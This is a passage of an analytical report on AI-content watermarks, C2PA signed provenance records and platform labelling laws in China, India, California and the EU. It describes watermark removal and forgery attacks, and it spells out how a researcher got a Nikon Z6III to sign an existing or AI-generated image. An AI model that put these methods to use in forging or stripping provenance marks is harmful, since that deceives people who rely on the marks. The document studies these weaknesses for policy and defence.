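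Goedecke (2026) concludes in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that anyone with a weaker, unmarked language model can remove a watermark by rewording the text. The tests largely support him when the user makes the effort. But rewording usually changes the text considerably and may introduce mistakes that the user has to find. Anthropic expects some of its watermark to survive light editing, and adds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person does the rewriting, but a student who has a second AI system rewrite an essay still hasn't written it.

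Image watermarks withstand everyday changes better than deliberate attacks. In a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, another machine learning conference, the organisers measured how many images a detector still flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and how much image quality had fallen. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the quality score combined pixel-level accuracy and visual appearance. The entry described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) came fifth of 65 and removed the mark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. It attacked StegaStamp, a watermark that had survived every case of added noise in Google's tests of everyday changes.

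*MarkNull* (2026) reports an attack on Google's deployed image watermark. The researchers watermarked 20 images, applied several kinds of removal and used Gemini to check whether the watermark was still detectable. It resisted the weaker kind of removal but failed badly against the more advanced kinds. Twenty images are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the test shows that a watermark that survives everyday changes almost perfectly can still be vulnerable to attack. *SynthID-Image* itself calls perfect security impossible and aims to make attacks difficult and expensive.

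Defences are also improving. *PGID* (2026) reports that almost none of the standard detectors could find their watermarks after a removal attack, but a new detection method restored detection to nearly 100% by reading traces left in the images. An attacker who knows about the new method may be able to remove those traces too. *WaveMark* (2026), a more recent proposal, is also based on the premise that a watermark can survive common distortions and still be removed by a deliberate attacker.

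A provider can improve its decoder at any time, but it can't replace the marks in pictures already in circulation. If somebody discovers a weakness in the encoder, every picture already marked with it remains vulnerable. A regulator whose tests find a watermark robust therefore can't assume that the same marks will still be robust a year later.

### Forged marks

A forged mark makes content appear to come from a generator that did not produce it. In the *PGID* tests, detectors accepted nearly 100% of forged images as watermarked before the researchers added a defence. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment in which attackers reworded unmarked text to imitate a watermark. The detector accepted at least 74% of the good paraphrases, although its expected false positive rate was one in 1,000. That experiment didn't test Claude's version either.

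Making a mark harder to remove can make it easier to forge. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that an image watermark called Stable Signature resisted forgery but was easy to remove, while one called Gaussian Shading resisted removal but was easy to forge. The paper's own design verified ownership correctly in 99% of cases under removal attacks and 96.3% under forgery. In the *PGID* tests, however, a different removal attack removed almost all of the message from Gaussian Shading's marks. A claim that a watermark resists removal therefore applies only to the attacks tested.

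Forgery can do more legal damage than removal. A teacher who finds no mark in an essay knows no more than she did before, but a forged mark looks like strong evidence against a named student. The detector's very low false positive rate makes that evidence more convincing, even though the rate covers only chance matches. Christ and colleagues prove that their detector almost never flags text written independently of the secret key, but text forged by someone who has learned from marked examples is not independent of the key.

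In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-made, and a watermark detector with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 catches five of them. About 0.2% of the resulting accusations are false. If somebody forges the watermark on one honest student's essay, the detector flags six students, one of whom is innocent, and the share of false accusations rises to about 17%. A lower false positive rate would not help that student, because the essay does carry the watermark.

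A forged mark could also harm someone whose recording is genuine. A politician filmed taking a bribe could point to the forged mark and call the video AI-generated. An attacker could also put a company's mark on incriminating material to make the company appear responsible. A court or university should therefore seek evidence besides the mark, such as the provider's records, earlier drafts or the original camera file.

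### Opening the detector to everyone

A public detector would let the accused student check the result and let anyone check a suspicious picture. Attackers could also use it to test whether they had successfully removed or forged a watermark. *SynthID-Image* suggests limiting how many queries each user can make, which slows attackers but also restricts fact-checkers with many pictures to check.

Releasing a detector's software is riskier than answering queries with it, because most text watermarks use the same secret key to make and read the mark. Anyone who could read the mark independently could also forge it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) proposes embedding a cryptographic signature in the text. The provider creates the signature with a private key and publishes a different key that can only verify it. This protects against someone making a new signature,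 but editing the text can still destroy the existing one.

Goedecke also objects to the EU's demand for interoperable marks, because he expects it to force providers to publish methods that depend on secrecy. The Code's option of a shared interface partly addresses this, because it need not reveal anyone's key. But an attacker can still learn from the detector's results, so a provider that opens its detector loses some security. Keeping the detector private isn't a complete defence either, because the attack in the *Watermarks in the Sand* proof doesn't use the detector.

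### Generators that leave no mark

SynthID-Text adds its watermark when the system picks each token, a step separate from the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. They can also leave out an image watermark that a separate program adds to the finished picture. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open-weight models is difficult because so many people run them independently.

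*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) proposes building a watermark into a model's parameters, so that every downloaded copy would carry it. The developer would have to choose to include the watermark, and nobody can add one to the copies of older models that people already have. An unmarked model can also reword the output of a marked one, which weakens the watermarks of companies that do comply.

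Commercial providers that don't mark their output leave a similar gap, and a detector that uses one company's key can't identify their text. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of AI-made essays come from systems that add watermarks, that students hand in 80% of those essays unaltered, and that the detectors recognise 95% of the unaltered ones. A teacher who could use every provider's detector would find about 61% of the AI-made essays. The other 39% would include most of the work by students who had planned to avoid detection.

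### What an ordinary mark can prove

Finding 61% of AI-made essays would still be useful. Many people who use AI have no reason to remove a watermark, and others don't know it exists or won't bother. None of the removal tests measures how many users try to remove one. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weak watermarks can help keep AI-made text out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder. Weak watermarks can also help trace an unaltered file. An occasional miss does little harm when the purpose is to filter training data.

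When a detector is used to accuse someone, the meaning of a positive result matters as much as the detector's accuracy. According to Anthropic, its watermark can establish only that "Claude was likely involved with the content at some point". It can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

A teacher who finds Claude's watermark in an essay has good reason to ask the student how she used Claude. If the university bans all use of AI for the assignment, a reliable detection may be strong evidence of a breach, provided nobody forged the watermark. But if the university allows students to improve their English with AI and requires the argument to be their own, the watermark can't show whether Claude supplied the argument or only improved the English.

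## Signed records of where content came from

A signed provenance record can hold much more than a watermark's short message, including the device or program that made a picture, when it was made, and later edits. The C2PA standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard draws on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, a BBC and Microsoft project.

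### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose the two footballers really do meet, and a press photographer takes their picture with a camera that supports C2PA.

1. The camera saves the picture and writes statements about it, such as the camera model, the time, and the fact that a camera captured it. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls these statements assertions.
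2. The camera computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the statements. If anyone changes a single pixel, the hash will no longer match.
3. The camera bundles the statements into a "claim" and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. The camera attaches a certificate, in which an organisation that vouches for keys states whose key this is. Buyers of one Nikon camera, for example, had to request a certificate online and load it onto the camera, as Nikon explained when it introduced the feature.

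The resulting package, called a manifest, is stored inside the file. A time-stamping service can add its own signed statement that the camera's signature existed at a particular time.

The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program. This changes the hash, so the camera's signature no longer matches the file. When she exports the picture, the program writes a new manifest that records the crop and the new hash, and signs it. The two manifests together form an edit history. C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant moments, like an export, because signing takes work and a file with fewer manifests is easier to check.

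So far only devices and programs have signed. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes an extension that lets a named person or organisation sign chosen statements separately, so the newspaper can add its own name.

When a reader opens the picture in a checking tool, the tool looks for a manifest, checks that the signature is valid and comes from a signer on a trust list, and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches. C2PA maintains trust lists for signers and time-stamping services (C2PA, 2025).

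### What a valid signature proves

If the picture passes, the reader knows whose key signed the statements and that the statements and the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that this doesn't make the statements true. A photographer can record the wrong date or stage the scene with two lookalikes, and the signed record will still be valid. A newspaper can also print a false caption under a correctly signed photograph.

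*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If an editing program leaves an edit out of the manifest, the reader will see a valid but incomplete history.

C2PA allows some data to sit outside the signature, so the guarantee covers only the protected parts of the file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location unprotected so that users can remove it later for privacy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in one of the phone's pictures, and a C2PA-approved checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change.

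### Declaring AI content and vouching for real content

AI companies use these records to declare that their systems made a picture, and the EU's Code calls for them alongside a watermark. Cameras and newspapers use the same format to certify the origin of their own material.

The AI company's declaration helps only if the people who handle the picture leave it in place. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as real can take a screenshot, which doesn't carry the declaration, or use an open-weight model that never adds one. As such models improve, more of the convincing fakes can come without a declaration, and a viewer who finds none has to judge the picture from its pixels.

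A newspaper, by contrast, wants readers to believe its photograph, so it has reason to keep the record. The reader's tool makes the same calculation whether fakes are crude or perfect, so it doesn't need to recognise them. A better generator can make a more convincing picture of the footballers, but this doesn't help it produce the newspaper's signature. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. They expect attention to shift from labelling AI content to certifying authentic content.

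This method protects only signed pictures. It also gives attackers a new target, because if they can get a trusted camera to sign a fake, the fake no longer has to look convincing to readers.

### Lost, false and misleading records

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, most uploads remove signed records, so most records never reach the reader. For example, Goedecke writes that a picture sent as a Facebook message has no manifest when the recipient downloads it.

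Someone can get a false record simply by displaying a generated picture on a good monitor and photographing the screen. The camera did capture the image, and the signature is valid. Goedecke also cites Neal Krawetz, a security researcher and co-author of *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, who warns that someone with a camera development kit can easily make a camera treat an existing image as a new photograph.

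An attacker can also steal a key. Young and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker removes the record and watermark from an AI-made image, then signs it with a stolen certificate and adds a statement that a camera captured it. Checking tools will accept the image until somebody reports the theft and the tools act on the report. An impostor might instead obtain a certificate in a name that looks like the newspaper's.

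Personal computers are especially hard to secure, because their owners can alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop an attacker from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using the key.

An accurate record can still mislead people. Someone who wants to discredit the genuine photograph of the footballers can use an AI tool to erase an unimportant detail in the background. The tool will add a valid record that AI altered part of the picture, and if a website shortens this to "AI-generated", the photograph will look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which area changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original.

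Golaszewski and colleagues found further weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and in products that use it. They could replace a file's timestamp undetected, because the signed data doesn't refer to it. Approved tools sometimes gave different results when checking whether the same picture was valid. Records can also become invalid when their certificates expire. A picture from a pilot scheme at the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file was unchanged. This could be a problem for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

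The group considers the underlying cryptography sound but says nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. That seems right if a C2PA record is the only evidence, but a newspaper that also has the photographer's original files and her account of the day depends much less on the record.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. A week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) reported that a reader, Adam Horshack, had found a way around the protection.

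The camera can blend two exposures into one picture, and the first can be an existing file on the memory card. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how Horshack tested this. He used a Z6III without C2PA to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then moved the memory card to a Z6III with C2PA and blended the photograph with a blank exposure, taken with the lens cap on. The result looked just like the first photograph, but the second camera signed it as its own. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted it.

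heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Horshack didn't need to break the camera's cryptography. The first file could come from any camera, and he also used the Z6III to sign an AI-generated image.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told customers that it would revoke the certificates, in an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Revoking a certificate invalidates the signature on every picture signed under it, so photographers who had used the camera honestly lost their proof too. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon apologised to them and promised to announce when the service would resume.

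Revoking the certificates had little effect at first because the available verification tools did not check for revocation by default. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that when Horshack forced a tool to check, his pictures correctly failed. More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's tool still reported the signature on the AI-generated image as valid. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, rejected the image, but neither tool showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

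The camera fault affected one feature of one model, and Nikon can fix it with new software. The fault in the checking tools is more serious because it affects every manufacturer. If a thief steals a key from any camera, the thief can keep signing fakes that some tools will accept, even after the manufacturer cancels the key.

### What Microsoft tested, and the attempted repairs

A watermark can help recover a lost record. The AI company stores a copy of the manifest and puts a reference number in the picture's watermark. If somebody strips the metadata, the company's tool can read the number, find the stored manifest and check its hash against the file.

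Young and colleagues examined how well such combinations would work. They assumed a company had generated and signed a picture in a secure data centre, and had given it a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get after various attacks and errors. For example, the manifest might be missing while the watermark is readable and the fingerprint matches. They worked these out on paper and did not measure how often each one occurs.

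Twenty of the combinations gave high confidence that the file and its record were unchanged. In all 20, either the attached manifest was valid or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly. These 20 are a third of the combinations, but that fraction doesn't measure how often the method works in practice. The report predicts that checks on most files will find nothing until C2PA is more widespread.

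If a platform removes the manifest and also compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches exactly, and the recovered record no longer gives high confidence. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so Young and colleagues would leave fingerprint matches to human investigators. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* adds that attackers can craft content that matches somebody else's record and so inherits that record's history.

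The Microsoft report recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate them from weaker ones. It also concludes that sophisticated attackers, such as governments, can probably defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. These admissions are more credible because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success. But The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* says it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow its own recommendations.

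Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't give high confidence. They recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of the hardware that hold the key and write the manifest where other software can't interfere. Current phones are fairly well suited to this because they can detect tampering with the operating system and confirm that the expected program is running.

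A secure enclave would not necessarily have stopped Horshack, because his camera used its key as designed, but to sign a picture from the memory card. Protection has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the signature, and even then somebody can get a signed picture by photographing a screen.

C2PA also launched a programme in 2025 to certify products and the organisations that issue certificates. Since version 2.3 of the specification, certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is, so a checking tool could treat a weakly protected camera differently from a secure data centre. Young and colleagues see the programme as a foundation for reliable checks. Golaszewski and colleagues object that it depends largely on manufacturers' reports about their own products, and that nobody examines the products' functions or source code. The altered location and the revoked Nikon certificate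 support this objection, since approved tools missed both. C2PA adopted some of these researchers' suggestions in version 2.3, but addressed none of their remaining concerns in version 2.4, released in April 2026.

### Who signs now, and California's duty from 2028

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. Young and colleagues also list Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, the Nikon Z6III and Google's Pixel 10 phones. Adobe has built the records into its editing programs, and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, attach them to generated files. The BBC helped develop the ideas behind the standard, and public bodies are trying it too, as in Arizona's pilot. But most pictures people see online still carry no usable record.

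*SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis by the California State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the state's three-step plan to label all generated content "fake", label much real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. The label "real" would overstate what a signature can prove, because a signed photograph of a generated image on a screen would also qualify.

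From 1 January 2028, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to let users include a hidden disclosure in what they record, and to switch it on by default. The disclosure must give the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. Makers must comply only as far as this is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. They face the same $5,000 daily penalty as AI companies.

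The duty applies to devices "first produced for sale in the state" from that date. National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) interprets this as any device produced for sale from 2028 onward. A manufacturer could argue that "first produced" exempts a model it launched in 2027 and still makes. Under either reading, cameras and phones that people already own are exempt.

SB 1000, the September 2026 law that rewrote the duties of AI companies, seems not to have changed the device duty. Morrison Foerster lists no change to it in the enacted law, and the committee's analysis of the June draft listed none either. That draft did remove the Act's definition of "latent", the device duty's word for a hidden disclosure. Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), released the day SB 1000 became law, also announced a ban on deleting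 digital watermarks.

A bigger weakness is that the device duty doesn't mention signatures. Cameras have long recorded their model and the time in Exif metadata, which is unsigned and can be edited by anyone. A manufacturer might argue that this already complies. Young and colleagues warn that California's wording could lead platforms to show people manipulated metadata of this kind. If so, the law would lead more people to see provenance information that lacks the cryptographic signature needed to verify it.

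### Privacy, cost and people without certified cameras

A record that helps a newspaper could endanger someone who secretly films a police beating, because the time, place and device may be enough to identify her even without her name. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* observes that some supporters want creators' identities always attached to their work, while some creators want to remain anonymous.

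C2PA responds that the records should be optional and that users can remove some sensitive details. A named person's signature is also separate from the camera's. However, the World Privacy Forum warns that companies can override these protections in their own products. For instance, Nikon required customers to register and request a certificate, which may let a manufacturer connect a photograph to a buyer. Microsoft is exploring ways to verify a signature while hiding the signer, from pseudonyms to stronger anonymity, and has released a prototype.

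Some of C2PA's privacy choices have weakened its security. When a tool checks with the issuer that a certificate is still valid, the issuer learns which certificate somebody is checking. To avoid this, C2PA made the check optional, which helps explain why tools went on accepting Nikon's revoked certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that tools instead download a list of all revoked certificates, so that the issuer doesn't learn which one they are checking. They also suggest extra signatures so that a user could remove her location without leaving it open to forgery.

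Another objection is cost. Goedecke estimates that C2PA adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. At 100 kilobytes per file, a platform with a billion pictures would need another 100 terabytes of storage, not counting backups, and would also have to pay to send the extra data to users. Keeping manifests in a separate database would make the files smaller, but someone would still have to pay for the database. Goedecke expects platforms won't preserve the records without more regulation.

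The hardest objection is that as more genuine pictures carry signed records, people have more reason to doubt a witness who has no certified device, even though she has done nothing differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 pictures from a protest are genuine and 100 are fakes without a record. If 5% of the genuine pictures carry signed records, the unsigned pictures include 855 genuine ones and 100 fakes, so about one in ten is fake. If 95% carry records, only 45 genuine pictures remain unsigned, and more than two-thirds of the unsigned pictures are fake.

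Young and colleagues recognise this risk, particularly for people who record human rights abuses. They recommend making secure devices widely available, including where internet access is unreliable, and teaching the public that a genuine picture may have no record. Showing only positive results would also avoid putting a warning on the witness's video. Yet Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more suspicious of unsigned material as signed material becomes common, and suggest that tools may then need to show an explicit notice when they can't establish where something came from. Anyone judging her video would have to look for other footage, check the location and, if it is safe, talk to her.

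## Platform duties to recognise and label AI content

Most people who see a witness's video online see it in a feed, and few will open a tool to check where it came from. Several laws therefore require a platform or publisher to put that information where viewers can find it. These laws differ in what the platform or publisher must first find out.

| Law | Who must act | What they can rely on | Must they judge unmarked content? |
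|---|---|---|---|
| China, since September 2025 | Platforms | Hidden labels and users' declarations | Yes |
| India, since February 2026 | Platforms with over 5 million users | Users' declarations, which they must verify | Yes |
| California, from January 2027 | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Provenance data in the file | No |
| EU, since August 2026 | Whoever used AI to make the content | Their own knowledge | No |

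### China's three notices

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require AI companies to put a hidden label in each file's metadata. A platform must look for this label in what users upload. The notice it shows viewers depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the notice states that the content is AI-generated.
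- If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the notice states that it might be.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or "other traces" of AI generation, the notice states that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

The first two notices only require a platform to read metadata and ask users. The third can require an unaided detector, and the measures don't say how strong the traces must be. The cautious wording at least means a platform doesn't have to call uncertain content either real or AI-generated. That caution also makes sense for declared content, because people often post material they didn't make. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine video could repost it and declare it AI-generated.

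In all three cases, the platform must add its name or code and information about the content to the file's metadata. If the file is later posted on another platform, the metadata may still show that the first platform suspected it was AI-generated.

In March 2025, before the measures applied, China Daily (2025) described a post that a platform had marked "Suspected AI-Generated Content" and shown to far fewer people. The platform's spokesperson said that users who did not declare AI content could also have their accounts suspended. Caixin Global (2025) reported that by the time enforcement began, large platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu had introduced disclaimers and detection tools, among other steps.

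The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge a label, or to harm other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. A photographer whose picture a platform wrongly marks as suspected AI-generated content therefore has some basis for a complaint. The measures leave penalties to other laws.

Users may ask an AI company for a copy without the visible label. Before providing one, the company must make clear that the user will be responsible for labelling it. The company must also keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

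### India's check on what users declare

India's amended rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, cover audio, images and video, but not text. Managing IP's *Regulating synthetically generated information* quotes the definition, which includes content "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" that appears authentic. Read literally, this includes a convincing fake made by hand in an ordinary editing program, which the EU's definition of a deep fake would not cover.

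Before a post goes live, a large platform must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, verify the answer and label synthetic content, according to the legal news site SCC Online. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that the technical checks must be reasonable and proportionate. Under the older rules, platforms had to "endeavour to deploy" such technology, but the amendment removed the word "endeavour", according to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary.

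When a user says an upload is AI-generated, the answer is easy to verify because hardly anyone has a reason to lie. A "no" is harder to verify. If the file contains a mark, the platform can detect a false answer by reading it. If somebody has removed the mark, or the generator never added one, the platform can examine only the picture itself. India's rule therefore requires platforms to judge whether unmarked content is AI-made, and to do so for every upload rather than only suspicious ones. If one upload in 100 were AI-made, even the most accurate image detector in the tests by Yu and colleagues would flag more real photographs than AI images.

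A platform that knowingly permits rule-breaking synthetic content fails in its duty of due diligence. It may then lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what its users post.

### California's duty to read records

California requires much less. Under AB 853, from 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, which in practice mostly means C2PA. The duty covers social media, file-sharing sites, search engines, and messaging services that let a user reach more than 100 people at once. Platforms must show whether such data is available, which AI system or device made the content, and whether there is a digital signature, and they must let users inspect the data.

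A platform doesn't have to ask users anything or run an unaided detector. If the picture of the footballers arrives without a record, the platform has nothing to report. The duty also doesn't seem to cover a company's private watermark unless it follows a recognised standard.

AB 853 also forbids platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data, where technically feasible. This ban may matter more than the duty to display the data, because platforms have been removing most provenance records on upload. A newspaper's signed photograph would keep its record as it moves between sites, even if few readers open the record.

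Platforms face the same $5,000 daily penalty as AI companies, which is little for a company with billions in revenue.

From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply a system that fails to add the marks California requires. This is the only one of these platform duties that applies to open-weight generators before anyone has used them. It can't affect copies people already have.

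### What the EU asks of publishers

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to deployers, such as the agency that made the footballers picture or a newspaper that publishes an AI-written article. They used the AI themselves, so they can comply without detecting anything.

According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, content can be a deep fake even if its subject does not exist, as long as the subject plausibly could. The content must also be able to seem authentic to its foreseeable audience. A picture of an invented footballer in a stadium might therefore need a label, but a picture of a dragon over the stadium does not.

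Evidently artistic or satirical works face lighter requirements. A work that also informs its audience needs the full label, so a documentary maker can't avoid it by calling a generated scene creative.

Articles on matters of public interest qualify for the editorial-review exception to labelling only if the review includes checking the facts and the public can identify who holds editorial responsibility. If an editor checks and approves an AI-written article and a colleague then has a chatbot rewrite two paragraphs, the newspaper loses the exception and must label the article.

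An authority would need the newspaper's editing records to tell whether the chatbot's changes came before or after the editor's approval, because a watermark couldn't show this. William Fry advises publishers to keep those records.

### When only missed items cost money

A platform that must judge whether unmarked content is AI-generated can set its detector to flag more or fewer items. In a hypothetical case, a platform checks 1,000 pictures, 10 of them AI-made, and pays €1,000 for each AI-made picture it fails to label.

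| Setting | AI pictures missed | Real pictures wrongly labelled | Cost if only misses cost money | Cost if each wrong label costs €50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 10 | €5,000 | €5,500 |
| Loose | 1 | 200 | €1,000 | €11,000 |

If the platform pays nothing for wrong labels, it saves €4,000 by choosing the loose setting, and 190 more people see their real pictures labelled as AI. If it had to pay €50 for each wrong label, the other setting would be cheaper.

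More generally, let *M* be the loss from a miss and *W* the loss from a wrong label. If an item has a probability *p* of being AI-made, the average loss is *pM* if the platform leaves it unlabelled and (1 − *p*)*W* if the platform labels it. The platform minimises its average loss by labelling every item for which *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*), which is about 5% in the example. If *W* is zero, it should label everything that might be AI-made, and viewers then learn nothing from the label.

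India's rules come closest to this imbalance. The word "knowingly" protects a platform that unknowingly misses a fake, but a platform whose own detector has flagged a video would struggle to claim ignorance, so adding the label is the safe choice. China's ban on harmful labelling partly offsets this pressure to label. California's platforms face little of it, because they only have to report what a record contains.

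A platform that fears punishment only for what it lets through has the same reason to label too much as to block too much. India's separate requirement that platforms automatically block certain content is a partial comparison. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) attributes a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms to this requirement. On 25 November 2026, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court to strike it down, alleging that it suppresses lawful political speech. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site, has brought its own challenge after Instagram restricted two of its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. Neither petition concerns AI labels, and blocking a video does more harm than labelling it.

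Platforms can also lose users' goodwill by mislabelling content. In 2024, Meta put the label "Made with AI" on photographs that people had barely edited. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reports that some Photoshop tools triggered the label even when 99% or more of the image was untouched by AI. Meta changed the wording after photographers complained. It had relied largely on marks in the files, so a platform's labels can mislead viewers even if it makes no mistakes about unmarked content.

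Platforms are starting to go beyond reading marks. In November 2026, X was testing automatic detection of posts that may be AI-generated, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). On 2 December, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos whose creators hadn't labelled them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects this to produce more false positives. Instagram admits that its systems may make mistakes, and lets creators ask for a review.

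If Instagram flags a creator's real video as AI-generated, she may lose most of her audience until somebody reviews it, so she might find it easier to accept a false label. The new rule gives people who do use AI a reason to disclose it, provided that Instagram doesn't also show labelled content to fewer people. On the Chinese platform in 2025, labelled content lost reach, which gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI.

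### How often platforms label marked content

Reading a mark should be the easy part. Journalists have tested it by making content with well-known generators and posting it.

| Test | Content posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
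| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials. All eight platforms removed them. Only YouTube labelled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that people had to click to see. One video can't give a reliable labelling rate, but none of the eight platforms fully supported the Content Credentials standard in this test.

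Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of the AI content. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. YouTube labelled about half of the content and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether content was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and the device used to upload it.

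Some of the failures began with the generator. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai website, although the company helps run the body behind the standard. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools (IPTC, 2026). Since the test used only three companies' generators, everything YouTube missed must have come from Meta or Google, which owns YouTube.

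The OpenAI result suggests that the technology works when both companies use it. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes keep the information for internal use. California's law will require them to show it.

These tests cover people who don't try to hide that their content is AI-made. Labelling rates would presumably be lower for content from open-weight models or from users who strip the marks. The testers posted only AI-made content, so the results don't measure how often platforms label real photographs as AI.

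AI Forensics, a research group, examined what people had already posted. Platforms or users had labelled about half of the posts with AI images in TikTok's search results. On Instagram they had labelled three out of 13 (23%), though that is a small sample. Many of the disclosures on TikTok were buried in long lists of hashtags.

Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a study of advertisements from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company flagged one file in 11 (about 9%) as containing AI media, and almost none of these disclosed it. But the ten visual detectors that Yu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 12% of real photographs on average. A detector with that error rate would flag more than one file in 11 even if no advertiser used AI, so the study's reliability depends on Resemble AI's false positive rate.

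### Can the public check for itself?

Someone who doubts a platform's label, or finds none, could turn to the AI companies' own detectors, which EU and Californian law now require them to supply. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for these detectors at 13 companies with more than a million monthly users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney. They could not find a dedicated public detector at seven of the companies. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

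The test took place only days after the laws took effect, and the EU had given providers of older systems until 2 December to comply. But California's duty had no grace period. The detectors' task was also relatively simple, since each had to recognise only its own company's output.

When the EU's grace period ended, large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text, according to *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026), published by EUobserver on 2 December. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

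The EU's Code of Practice deliberately restricts the less reliable text detectors to specialists, which partly explains his disappointment. Companies have less excuse with images, where watermark detectors are more reliable.

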